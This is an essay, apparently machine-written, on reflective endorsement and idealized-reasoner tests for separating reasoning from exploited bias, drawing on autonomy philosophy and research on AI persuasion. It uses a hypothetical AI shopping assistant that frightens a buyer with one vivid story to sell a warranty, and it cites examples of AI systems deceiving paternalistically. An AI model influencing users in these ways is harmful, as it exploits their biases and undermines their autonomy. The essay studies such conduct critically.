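# Reflective endorsement and idealized-reasoner tests for separating reasoning from exploitable bias

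## What line are these tests meant to draw?

Philosophers, behavioural economists and researchers who study persuasion by artificial intelligence (AI) use versions of reflective endorsement tests and idealized-reasoner tests to judge whether an influence on a person was legitimate. The tests are meant to separate cases in which people changed their minds by reasoning from cases in which someone exploited a flaw in their thinking. In a reflective endorsement test, the person thinks the influence over and approves or disapproves of it. An idealized-reasoner test depends instead on whether the same person would approve if they knew more or reasoned better.

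### Influence, bias and exploitation

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines influence, the broadest term, as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour. It defines persuasion as influence that works through a person's thinking and that the person could in principle resist. Persuasion can be rational, relying openly on reasons and evidence, or manipulative, covertly exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides.

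A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as judging how common an event is by how easily an example comes to mind. Shortcuts often give good answers. A bias is an error in a predictable direction, unlike noise, which is random error. An influence exploits a bias when it works because of the error, so the same message would not work on someone who did not make that error.

Mara is buying a laptop and thinks it has a 20% chance of failing within three years. An AI shopping assistant shows her one vivid story of a failure, her estimate rises to 60%, and she buys the warranty. The assistant may have exploited a bias if she treated a single memorable case as a failure rate. If the story gave her a good reason to revise her estimate, the assistant persuaded her rather than manipulated her.

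Many definitions of manipulation depend on this difference. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting heuristics or biases. To apply that description to Mara, someone must first draw the line between reasoning and bias by deciding which of her responses count as reasoning and which count as exploitable error.

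These tests are meant to separate legitimate persuasion from manipulation, which measuring how much people change their minds does not do. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants and recorded changes in belief and behaviour after conversations with an AI model. They called the result "persuasive efficacy" and avoided the word "manipulative", because legitimate arguments as well as manipulative ones might have contributed to a participant's change of mind. Jones and Bergen suspect that there is no clear line in many cases, such as the selective use of true facts.

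### Why behaviour alone cannot supply the line

In Mara's case, a failure would cost $300 and the warranty costs $90. At a 20% chance of failure, her expected loss is $60, so on money alone the warranty is a bad buy. At 60%, the expected loss is $180 and the warranty is worth buying. An observer who knows only that she bought it after reading the story can explain the purchase by saying that fear made her overestimate the odds. But the observer can just as well suppose that she still puts the odds at 20%, that the story made her worry, and that she will gladly pay an extra $30 to stop worrying. On that account she made no mistake, because she paid a price she finds fair for reassurance.

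Research on real warranties partly supports each account. Abito and Salant (2019), in *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes*, traced the strong demand for extended warranties to buyers' distorted ideas of how often products fail. Telling people the failure probabilities significantly reduced what they would pay. Huysentruyt and Read (2008), in *How do people value extended warranties?*, also found that consumers greatly overestimate both the likelihood and the cost of a breakdown, but these overestimates did not by themselves explain the purchases. The best predictor was the "peace of mind" that buyers expected. Both pairs of researchers had to do more than watch sales, either by giving people information or by asking them questions. Even so, a buyer who pays for peace of mind with little regard to the odds might have an unusual taste or be making a different mistake.

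The difficulty is general. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour never settles both what a person wants and how the person errs. They describe a person by two objects. A reward function, R, gives a score to each action in each situation and stands for what the person wants. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all the person's skill, shortcuts and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person when

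p(R) = π.

The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the equation true. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores R and always outputs π. More observation cannot help identify the reward function, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows the policy perfectly. Mara's remarks about her own wishes don't help either, because making a remark is also behavior, and a suitable planner will account for it.

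Some of the fitting pairs are absurd. In one, Mara wants nothing and her planner just lists her actions. In another, she is perfectly rational and always wants to do exactly what she does, so she has no biases for an advertiser to exploit. In a third, she wants the opposite of everything she does and always acts against what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that hypotheses like these can't be ruled out by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually do. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates a description of the thing in question. The absurd pairs take barely more code than the policy itself. A sensible pair takes a good deal more, because it must also include details such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, and why it seems to shift it more for chocolate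 than for wine. Their case for this extra complexity is qualitative, and they state it as a conjecture.

A second result does not depend on that conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the reward function in any sensible pair, and reverse the planner to match, the new pair fits the same behaviour and is about as short in any reasonable programming language. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a Mara who wants to keep her money from one who wants to lose it but is very bad at doing so.

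Armstrong and Mindermann also apply their framework to manipulative advertising. On their definition, an AI system overrides what a person wants when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour falls far short of what R would recommend. The definition can't be applied until someone chooses R. An advert might change what a rational shopper wants, or it might disable the shopper's rationality and leave their wants unchanged. The shopper would behave the same way in both cases but have a complaint only in the second, so a theory of exploitation can't rely on behaviour alone to distinguish them.

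Their poker example suggests that looking inside the person's head might help, up to a point. Alice holds a strong hand and calls. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have inferred from his confident play that his hand is better. The action is the same, but the two aims are opposite. If Alice were a computer program whose variables meant what their names suggest, someone reading the code could tell which aim she had. This is harder with a brain, which has no named variables.

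To break the tie, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is a premise about what people are likely to want or what counts as approximately rational. Observation cannot provide this premise. People often agree when they judge someone irrational, so they must already share some premises of this kind. Asking the person may not settle the question because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases.

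### What later work has changed

The theorem still holds, but later researchers have looked for assumptions or kinds of evidence that make an answer possible. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) points out that these assumptions can be weaker than perfect rationality.

Economists face a related problem when they try to recover preferences and beliefs from people's choices over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews methods for doing this. Even if a person maximizes expected reward, their choices don't determine both their preferences and their beliefs without further restrictions. When the preferences are obvious, researchers can infer the beliefs. For example, professional tennis players want to win the game, so researchers could infer what servers believe about the effect of their serves. Another common restriction is "rational expectations",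 the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. In Mara's case, this would rule out a mistake about the odds before anyone had looked for one.

Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, get further by assuming more about the mind. In their model a deliberate system takes control with probability α and picks the best option according to a fixed ranking. The rest of the time an automatic system picks options at random, in proportion to a weight w that may reflect salience or familiarity. The probability of choosing option x from a menu S is

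α × [1 if x ranks best in S, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) × w(x) / (sum of the weights in S).

The choice probabilities for all menus of two and three options uniquely determine α, the weights and the deliberate ranking. Choices alone still don't establish the missing line, because the division between the two systems is built into the model. Masatlioglu and Vu note that the same formula has other interpretations. For example, it also describes a person who sometimes follows a ranking that somebody else recommended, in which case the "deliberate" ranking need not be the person's own.

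Another approach is to train a model on examples of behaviour paired with the goals behind them, as Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do in *Supervised Reward Inference*. The model learns to infer goals without an explicit theory of error, and it came close to the maximum score on an earlier benchmark of flawed behaviour. But someone must already know the goals behind the training examples, and new behaviour has to resemble those examples. The first requirement is a problem for warranty buyers, because their goals are in dispute.

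For some biases, experiments can distinguish biased people from unbiased ones when passive observation cannot. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) modelled users who repeatedly choose among options with uncertain payoffs. They proved that a user with a fixed distortion in how they perceive payoffs can act exactly like an unbiased user in a world with different payoffs. Confirmation bias, which makes users filter out bad news more strongly the more confident they are, is easier to expose by intervention. After a run of deliberate failures, the unbiased user gives up on an option, while the biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, this separated the two types within 16 to 27 rounds. The same intervention can reveal nothing about a fixed distortion, and Biechy and colleagues say that nobody should fabricate outcomes for real users. Their test also assumes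 that bias means misperceiving payoffs, so it is useful for finding people who meet that definition but cannot justify the definition itself.

All these methods depend on some link between wants and behaviour, whether a researcher writes it down or a model learns it from data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any realistic model of that link will be partly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that under certain conditions a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred wants, but Schwarzer and colleagues cite settings in which tiny modelling errors can produce enormous errors in those inferences.

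### Two families of tests

The tests can be understood as proposals for the missing normative assumption. Each names an authority whose verdict is to count as reasoning.

Under the reflective endorsement test, an influence is legitimate if the person would approve of it after reflecting on it and on how it worked. Jones and Bergen, drawing on earlier work about autonomy, similarly say that people who are rationally persuaded come to endorse their new beliefs when they understand how and why their beliefs changed, whereas people who discover manipulation feel "played". To apply the test, Mara would need to learn that the assistant chose one vivid story and that reading it tripled her estimate, and then consider whether she approves of having been influenced that way. She might be glad of the warranty and still resent the method, so the result depends on which of the two she is judging.

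The idealized-reasoner test evaluates an influence by what an improved version of the same person would believe, choose or advise. Proposals differ on how much improved that version should be. The philosopher Christian Tarsney sets a fairly modest standard, in which the person has seen all the available relevant information and has had adequate time to deliberate. The test also has two versions, each involving a different question about Mara.

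In the outcome version, the test is whether the influence moved the person towards or away from the idealized person's verdict, regardless of how it did so. The story moved the actual Mara closer to that verdict if the improved Mara would put the chance of failure at 50%, and further from it if she would put it at 15%.

A message passes the response version if the idealized person, given the same message, would have changed their mind in the same way. Suppose the improved Mara also starts at 20% and reads the same story. The story passes if her estimate would also climb to 60%, and fails if she would treat it as one case among a great many laptops and hardly move. A message could pass the outcome version and fail this one if it pushed Mara towards an accurate figure by a route that no careful reasoner would take. Both versions also apply to the purchase. The outcome version tests whether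 the improved Mara would want the warranty, and the response version tests whether this story would convince her to buy it.

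## When does a person's own endorsement make an influence legitimate?

The reflective endorsement test grew out of philosophical work on autonomy, the ability to govern one's own life. Philosophers wanted to know what makes a desire a person's own rather than something that merely drives them. Harry Frankfurt proposed an answer in 1971, and Gerald Dworkin and John Christman each revised it to handle people for whom it seemed to give the wrong result.

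### From approving of a desire to approving of its history

Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires (desires to do something) from second-order desires (desires about one's own desires). A second-order volition is the wish that a particular desire move you to act. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* describes the three drug addicts Frankfurt used to illustrate the idea. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wishes that his desire to stay off it would move him instead. The wanton has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires moves him. The willing addict is happy to act on his craving.

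All three addicts do what they want when they take the drug. Frankfurt's explanation of the unwilling addict's trouble is that he doesn't want to be moved by that desire. Even approval may not be enough for free will. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's teaching notes, Frankfurt says that the match between a person's desires and their approval may be "only a happy chance". The philosopher Scanlon explains that the willing addict acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug, but lacks free will because he only happens to like the desire he acts on.

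Frankfurt would ask whether Mara wants fear of a breakdown to move her when she shops. But as the willing addict suggests, if she would have bought the warranty after hearing the story whether or not she approved of being frightened, her approval reflects what she thinks of the influence but gave her no control over it.

Second-order desires have causes too. *Wanting to Want*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Larry, who was raised to believe that homosexuality is wrong. Larry is attracted to his friend Ted and desperately wants not to be. On Frankfurt's account, the attraction looks like the alien force and the disapproval like Larry's own view, even though other people instilled the disapproval. According to the post, Larry really wants to do the right thing but is mistaken about what that is. One could also object to how he came to disapprove of himself, whether or not his belief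 is false.

Dworkin made room for that second objection. He wanted to know whether different techniques for controlling behaviour affect autonomy in different ways, so his account had to cover people whose approval somebody else had shaped. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) he held that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them and this identification meets procedural constraints, a condition he called "procedural independence". Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, illustrates it with a wife who devotes her life to her husband's comfort and sincerely approves of doing so, because nobody ever made her aware that she could live differently. She passes Frankfurt's test but lacks the procedural independence that Dworkin requires.

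Vice takes procedural independence to rule out influences such as force, deception and brainwashing. It can't rule out all outside influence, since nobody forms their values alone. Dworkin acknowledged that spelling out the limit requires distinguishing influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them. This is very close to the distinction between reasoning and bias that the test was supposed to provide. Dworkin put no limits on what an autonomous person may value, and allowed that such a person could be a tyrant or a slave. A test based on his view would therefore check whether Mara's views about risk are her own, but not whether they are sensible.

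Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, turned from the history of the endorsement to the history of the desire. He imagines a woman whose culture fiercely taught her to be a humble companion to her husband, however unhappy that made her. She moves to a society full of opportunities and stays with her oppressive husband anyway. Nothing holds her back except her own desires. Her trouble, as Christman describes it, is that she acquired those desires in a way that never let her weigh them against reasonable alternatives. On his definition, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

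1. she was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed;
2. she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended;
3. her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, unless she autonomously chose to expose herself to it and made that choice with a clear head;
4. her reflection and the desires that result from it are minimally rational.

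The third condition excludes factors such as drugs and emotional stress. It requires only that they be absent, so there is no need for an endless series of endorsements, each approving the one before.

Christman later changed the second condition so that it depends on whether a person would feel alienated from a trait once she knew its history. *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* describes a devoted revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, it isn't autonomous. To be alienated from a trait is to feel constricted by it, as if by an outside force, and to want to reject it and resist its effects. People can avoid alienation without wholeheartedly endorsing everything about themselves, and Christman thinks that an ironic acceptance of one's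 inner conflicts may even be healthy.

Quante (2013), in *Autonomous by Default*, objects that this condition is too easy to meet. If only deep alienation counts, Christman's condition excludes people who can't present a minimally settled sense of themselves to others, and gives no way to sort the many cases between that state and wholehearted endorsement. The objection matters a great deal for everyday influence, because nearly every sales trick would pass. Mara, for example, won't feel estranged from herself over a $90 warranty. A usable test has to count a milder reaction, such as not wanting anyone to influence her that way again.

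### What Mara might endorse, and when

Mara could approve of the outcome, either the warranty or the belief that led her to buy it. She could approve of the process that changed her estimate when she heard the story. Or she could approve of a standing policy of letting assistants influence her in some general way.

In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Mele (1993) gives an example of a policy. Spectators have played pranks on a sprinter by shouting at the start of a race, so she decides, after reflection, to ignore such shouts unless she sees something blocking her path. When the next shout makes her briefly want to stay put, she runs anyway. She has no time to reflect then and doesn't need to, because she has already decided how much weight a shout deserves.

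The answer can also depend on when we ask. Here is one plausible set of answers from Mara.

| What Mara judges | Before she reads the story | After she learns how it worked | Approves both times? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the warranty | No | Yes | No |
| Letting one vivid story triple her estimate | No | No | No |
| Letting the assistant warn her about what can go wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mara comes to accept the warranty, but she resents the method when she finds out about it. Even after one bad warning, she still wants the assistant to warn her about unlikely losses because she knows she tends to ignore them.

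Christman's two accounts lead to different conclusions about Mara. In 1991 he said that a person's attitude to how a preference came about matters, even if they like the result. In his example, it matters how I came to be in love, not whom I end up loving. On that account the assistant did something wrong, because Mara would have resisted the story's effect had she noticed it. In the later account, Christman says he might think his upbringing too restrictive and still accept the person it made him. Mara likewise resents the story but keeps the warranty without wishing to disown it, so her new preference passes.

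The earlier account is better suited to judging whether someone exploited Mara. A swindler who lies about a laptop may happen to sell a good one, but the buyer's satisfaction doesn't excuse the lie. The later account is more useful for deciding whether Mara should keep treating the preference as her own, which she can reasonably do even if it began with a trick.

If we ask people whether they endorse an influence before they are exposed to it, it can't affect their answer. But people often can't see the value of a change until it has happened. Christman notes that we often wouldn't want to be in love with a certain person until we are. Asking afterwards allows for such discoveries, but the influence may have produced the approval as well as the choice. Requiring approval at both times guards against this, but it also treats as illegitimate every welcome change that the person once opposed.

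That problem is much smaller when the question is about the process. A student may be appalled by a proof's conclusion even though she agreed beforehand that a valid proof should convince her. Asking about the process both before and after therefore allows for surprising conclusions. This test fails mainly when people learn new standards. Before taking a statistics course, for example, Mara might have denied that records of thousands of laptops should outweigh her neighbour's bad experience with one.

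A policy is harder to judge because it can be described more or less specifically. Mara approves of "warnings about what can go wrong" but would reject "whichever story is most likely to make me buy", although both describe what the assistant did. Christman faces the same problem when he asks people to consider how a desire arose. He allows any description that the person can grasp and that doesn't plainly contradict a true account at a deeper level. That rule would let the assistant use the flattering description, which is true but incomplete. To use the test fairly, we would have to include any detail that would change Mara's answer.

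### Turning endorsement into a test for bias

Christman's early account concerned desires, but in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, he extended it to character traits, tendencies and many other psychological states. We can therefore apply it to the tendencies that advertisers and AI assistants use. A response counts as reasoning if the person would keep relying on it after seeing how it works. If the person would want to stop, it counts as a bias, and someone who uses it to influence them is exploiting what is an error by that person's own standards.

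"Would go on relying on it" has to mean that the person would approve of relying on it, because some responses persist after we reject them. Christman observes that learning about his body doesn't stop him from being tired, even when he would prefer to keep working. The story may also keep frightening Mara after she has decided that it deserves little weight. Her fear would still be a bias on this test, because she wouldn't approve of relying on it.

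Suppose a repair technician tells Mara that a laptop has a weak hinge, and she believes it without understanding the engineering. She will happily go on trusting in that way if she learns that she believed the technician because of a good record with this brand, but not if she learns that a confident voice would have convinced her just as easily. The test therefore counts much deference to experts as reasoning, which is an advantage over any test that admits only arguments the listener can check. It also explains how someone can abuse deference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists, as one manipulative tactic, making a woman doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice. She might be glad to rely on good advisers and still object to being made dependent on this one.

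Defaults are options that take effect unless a person chooses otherwise. Suppose Mara's employer enrols her in a pension plan by default and she leaves it alone. She may be content to go on that way even after learning that she stayed in because it was easy and because she assumed someone had chosen the plan with care. Now suppose an online shop ticks the warranty box for her and she leaves that alone too. When she learns that the shop ticks the boxes that earn it the most, she wants to stop following its defaults. On this test, the same habit counts as reasoning with her employer and as a bias in the shop, so we can't make a list of biased mental processes and call any use of them exploitation. We have to look at where the person is using the process and who set it off.

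Defenders of such techniques sometimes reply that a choice has to be arranged in some way, so arranging it deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded subway car who can't avoid bumping into people, but who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. The fact that he had to bump into someone doesn't excuse the bump he chose. Similarly, the shop must leave the box either ticked or empty, but Mara can still object to its reason for ticking it.

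Fear is the hardest of these to classify, because people use it in more than one way. Mara may treat her fear as evidence that laptops often fail. If she saw that her fear grew with the vividness of one story and would have been the same if failures were rare, she would presumably stop using it to estimate the odds. But she may also be paying for peace of mind, and she can consistently think that her fear is a poor guide to the odds and that relief from it is worth the money. She might still object to a seller frightening her in order to sell her that relief.

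People can also misjudge their own responses when they reflect on them. Christman discusses Jude, the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is in love with his cousin Sue while still married to someone else. He breaks into cold sweats at the thought of her leaving, but on reflection he concludes that he feels a friend's concern for a relative. His jealousy is a more accurate sign of what he feels than his considered opinion. Similarly, someone who has learned to be ashamed of fear could disown their fear of a real danger, and the test would then classify a good response as a bias.

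Christman adds that conscious reflection reaches only a small part of what drives behaviour, so people can't see how a response works just by looking inward. Mara needs someone else to tell her how a vivid story affects people's estimates, and she needs the failure figures to know how far off hers was. Without those facts, she might endorse a response that regularly misleads her. Her endorsement would fail Christman's requirement of minimal rationality if her beliefs contradicted one another or she reasoned illogically, but the requirement is less effective at excluding consistent beliefs based on wrong information.

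### The smoker who asks for fear, and the truth nobody wanted

A smoker might ask a friend to send her gruesome pictures of diseased lungs whenever she is about to light a cigarette. She already knows the health statistics, but they haven't stopped her from smoking. She expects the pictures to work by filling her with more dread than any single cigarette could justify. She approves of this beforehand and is grateful afterwards. The influence easily passes the reflective endorsement test, even though the way it changes her behavior has little to do with reasoning.

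Her friend hides nothing, but her awareness alone can't explain why the pictures are acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several accounts on which manipulation is covert influence, including one on which it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. On those accounts, one might say her friend isn't manipulating her. But the same entry points out that people usually notice nagging and guilt trips, and we call those manipulative anyway.

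A better reply is that her request makes them acceptable, and Christman's third condition explains why. A person may autonomously expose herself to something that will inhibit her reflection, provided she chooses this with a clear head. The smoker used her judgement when she asked for the pictures on Sunday, and on Monday her friend is carrying out that decision. Her request also limits what he may do, since she didn't ask him to invent a tumour on her scan or frighten her into lending him money. If she has a craving and begs him to stop, he has some reason to give more weight to what she said with a clear head, though less if she calmly repeats her plea the next day.

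The reply shows that the influence is legitimate, but it doesn't turn the smoker's dread into reasoning. She uses the dread to keep herself from smoking, not to judge how dangerous smoking is. The test for bias therefore needs a narrower reading, in which relying on a response means treating it as a guide to what is true or worth doing. On that reading, the dread is a bias that her friend has permission to use. A person's endorsement of a policy can make an influence legitimate even when she can't endorse the process in this narrower sense.

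The opposite case is good reasoning that the listener hates. Mara's accountant shows her bank records proving that her business partner, who is also her oldest friend, has been stealing from her. She checks the records and can find no innocent explanation. She had asked never to hear anything bad about this friend, and afterwards she wishes the accountant had kept quiet. The test may seem to rule out a sound argument because Mara did not want to hear it.

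But Mara objects to being told, and she hates what she now has to believe. She still accepts the records as evidence. If asked whether bank records should count when she wants to know where her money went, she would say yes, and she would use them again. Jones and Bergen describe people who discover manipulation as realising that they can't understand their own motivations, but Mara understands exactly why she changed her mind. She may have a fair complaint that the accountant ignored her request, but that is different from having been manipulated. Similarly, few people would welcome being made to feel guilty, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they plan to do is seriously immoral.

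The case is harder if the listener also rejects the method. Suppose a man believes that statistics should never count against the herbal remedy his family has always used. A doctor shows him a well-run trial in which the remedy had no effect, and he finds that he no longer believes in it. He sees this as a weakness and wants his old confidence back. The trial was good evidence, but he would not endorse its influence on him.

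We could accept that, by the man's own standards, the doctor influenced him in the wrong way. Few people will be comfortable with that, since anyone could then turn good evidence into manipulation by refusing to respect it. The best reply uses Christman's fourth condition. The man relies on statistics when he buys insurance and chooses a safe car, so if he has no reason to treat the remedy differently, his refusal is inconsistent and does not count as minimally rational reflection. This reply works for most people, who rarely reject a kind of evidence everywhere, but not for someone who rejects statistics consistently. To say that such a person reasoned well when the trial convinced him, we have to appeal to a standard of good reasoning that he doesn't share, so his own endorsement no longer settles whether the influence was legitimate.

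### Actual and hypothetical endorsement

Most people never think about what has influenced them, so the test would rarely apply if it required actual endorsement. Christman's revolutionary hasn't considered how she came by her devotion, because she has forgotten the kidnapping. To say that something is already wrong with her devotion, we must appeal to hypothetical endorsement, meaning what she would think if she did reflect.

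In 1988 Dworkin tried to do without either kind. According to Vice, he came to think that autonomy requires only the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's reasons for acting, because brainwashing damages a person's ability to accept or reject influences. Vice objects that someone could have this capacity and never exercise any control over their life. Christman similarly describes a person who can reflect but never does, and who blithely acts on traits she would find unacceptable if she did. He concludes that autonomy depends on how the reflection would turn out.

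This gives other people considerable power. As Quante points out, an onlooker can now reflect on the person's behalf and credit them with the result. A review of Christman's later book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the same concern about political debate, where "the rest of us" could judge for others whether they would stand by their commitments. An assistant that frightens Mara could likewise defend doing so by claiming that she would have approved if asked.

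The defence is weak because a hypothetical endorsement doesn't give permission the way an actual one does. When the smoker asks for the pictures, she gives her friend a permission he wouldn't have had just by correctly predicting that she would ask. We do let predictions stand in for consent when we can't ask, as when surgeons operate on an unconscious patient. But the assistant was already talking with Mara and could have taken a few seconds to ask whether she wanted to hear frightening stories about laptops, so predicting her answer was a poor substitute for asking.

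Hypothetical disapproval is a better ground for a complaint. If Mara would object once she learned what the story did to her estimate, the assistant can't defend itself by pointing out that she never objected, since she didn't know there was anything to object to.

Christman is wary of the power that hypothetical reflection might give to others. He accepts that most people know themselves less well than theories of autonomy often assume, but holds that we should still treat them as the main representatives of their own values and ask them to appraise those values for themselves. Quante recommends what he calls a default-and-challenge structure, in which we presume that people are autonomous unless we have reason to doubt it. For influence, that would mean accepting Mara's account of why she bought the warranty until we have a specific reason to question it, such as her never having seen the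 failure rate.

Hypothetical endorsement is more useful for classifying a response than for establishing permission to use it. When we say that Mara's reaction to the story was a bias by her own standards, we are making a claim about standards she already has. We can support it with evidence, such as her complaints about similar sales talk or the way she discounts a single bad review of a restaurant. A prediction of what she would endorse has authority because it is based on her actual attitudes, and it has less when the imagined reflection goes far beyond them. We can predict fairly well what Mara would say on learning that one story had tripled her estimate, but a prediction of what she would say after years of studying statistics and consumer law would depend much more on the views of the person making it.

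## What would an idealized version of the person believe or choose?

Philosophers first used idealized versions of a person to explain what is good for that person. A person's good can't simply be whatever they want now, because people often want things by mistake. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert, 2016) discusses Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it contains gin, when it contains petrol. An outside expert could tell him what to want, but might have different tastes. A better-informed version of the man would still like gin but wouldn't drink from the glass.

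### From facing the facts to giving advice

In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through "cognitive psychotherapy", a process in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind every piece of information that could affect the desire. Murphy (1999) quotes his definition, which counts a desire as rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it, and as irrational if it can't withstand clear and repeated judgments about established facts. According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Brandt limited this information to the science of the person's day, other facts supported by publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic. Brandt called the reflection "value-free" because nobody tells the person what to value.

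Mara would have to picture a broken laptop, as she did when she read the assistant's story. But if one laptop in five fails, she would also have to picture the four that keep working, and the $90 she would no longer have. Brandt would call her wish for the warranty irrational if it then faded. He wants people to imagine the facts vividly, so on his account the problem is that Mara vividly imagined only one of them, not that the assistant's story was vivid.

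Brandt required only available information, but Peter Railton requires full information. Rosati (1995) describes this change as a natural response to fairly obvious objections to Brandt's limit. Loeb (1995) quotes Railton's view that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information. This idealized person also makes no cognitive errors and has no lapses of instrumental rationality, which is skill at choosing the means to one's ends.

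Railton's account also separates the person who judges from the person whose good is in question. A fully informed Mara might know enough electronics to repair any laptop herself, so she would have no use for a warranty. That tells us little about whether a warranty would be good for the actual Mara, who can't repair one. On Railton's account, the actual Mara's good depends on what the fully informed Mara would want for her as she is.

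Michael Smith defended this separation in his 1995 paper "Internal Reasons". In *Ethics and the A Priori*, he summarizes the choice as between following our idealized selves' advice and following their example. An ideal advisor says what the actual person should do in their actual situation, while an ideal exemplar shows what the idealized person would do in their own situation.

Smith's best-known case, adapted from Gary Watson, is a squash player so angry after a humiliating defeat that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. If the actual player tried to do the same, she would lose control once she was within reach of her opponent. An ideal advisor would know this and want her to leave the court and calm down.

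The exemplar is also a poor guide to when we should learn more. She already has all the information, so she has no reason to look anything up. If Mara's reasons matched the exemplar's, Mara would have no reason to check the failure rate before she buys. Tubert calls this problem the conditional fallacy. The improved person lacks the shortcomings that gave the actual person a reason to act.

Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, replied that the exemplar model can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms, and argued that a theory based on advice loses the connection between a person's reasons and what would motivate them if they were rational. Tubert defends the advisor model against this charge. The dispute matters less for judging influence, because we can ask whether the assistant misled Mara without supposing that the answer would motivate her.

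An advisor still has to know which of the person's desires to respect. Tubert distinguishes motivated desires, which depend on other desires through reasoning, from unmotivated ones, which do not. The man's desire to drink from this glass is motivated because it depends on his desire for gin and his belief about what the glass contains, so the advisor can discard that desire. His desire for gin is unmotivated, and the advisor treats it as part of his circumstances, along with his abilities.

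Tubert's distinction applies to Mara's two possible reasons for buying the warranty. If she wants it only because she thinks laptops often fail, an advisor who knows they rarely do can dismiss that desire. If she dislikes worrying and would pay to avoid it, the advisor has to take that into account, even if the advisor isn't a worrier.

Philosophers still disagree about whether an idealization may correct basic desires as well. Tubert says that unmotivated desires aren't open to the same rational criticism. Smith argued that reasoning towards a more coherent set of desires could add some and remove others, and that fully rational people would all converge on the same desires. Overton (1996), reviewing Smith's paper, saw no obvious reason why this process must change all of a person's arbitrary desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith thinks his earlier explanation of how reason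 can criticize such desires was wrong, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, adapted the ideal advisor to judge statements that AI systems produce. He wanted a standard that would also cover true but misleading statements. For example, a politician who knows that a plan will raise everyone's taxes can truthfully say that some people may have to pay more. A news channel can constantly report real crimes by members of one group and give viewers a false idea of how often that group commits crimes.

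Tarsney also wanted to avoid claims about what an AI system believes or intends. Philosophers disagree about whether current systems have beliefs or intentions, and a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous either way.

He also required the standard to be subjective, that is, to depend on what the listener would endorse under favourable conditions. An objective standard depends on what is true, justified or good. For example, the survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts a system as deceptive when its signals lead someone to form incorrect beliefs and to act in ways that benefit the system. To apply that definition, someone other than the listener has to decide which beliefs are incorrect.

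Tarsney objects that objective standards permit, and may even require, paternalism. An AI system designed to give people justified beliefs might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that they keep believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. One designed to serve their interests might exaggerate the short-term health benefits of exercise. To distinguish this kind of paternalism from harmful manipulation, someone would have to make controversial judgments about what is rational and good. In practice, developers or regulators would be using AI to promote their own beliefs and values. Tarsney adds that where such judgments aren't controversial, paternalism is generally unnecessary.

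He therefore describes favourable conditions that people could actually be in, or nearly so. A person is in semi-ideal conditions with respect to a question or a choice if:

1. someone has presented her with all the available information that is relevant to it;
2. she has had adequate time to deliberate, given how difficult it is.

These conditions are much weaker than Railton's. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet, so Mara would see published repair records but not the manufacturer's private ones. Tarsney doesn't assume that she deliberates rationally or knows what the records show, since she might draw the wrong conclusion from them. She also has adequate time rather than unlimited time and resources.

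These limits all keep the test to something researchers can carry out. They can give Mara the published records and a free weekend, then ask her what she thinks, but they can't find out what a perfectly rational Mara with all the facts would think. Anyone who claims to know could be substituting their own opinion for hers.

### How Tarsney defines deception and manipulation

Tarsney uses these conditions to define deception and manipulation. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. The wording of the definition of deception did not change when *Philosophical Studies* published the paper in 2025.

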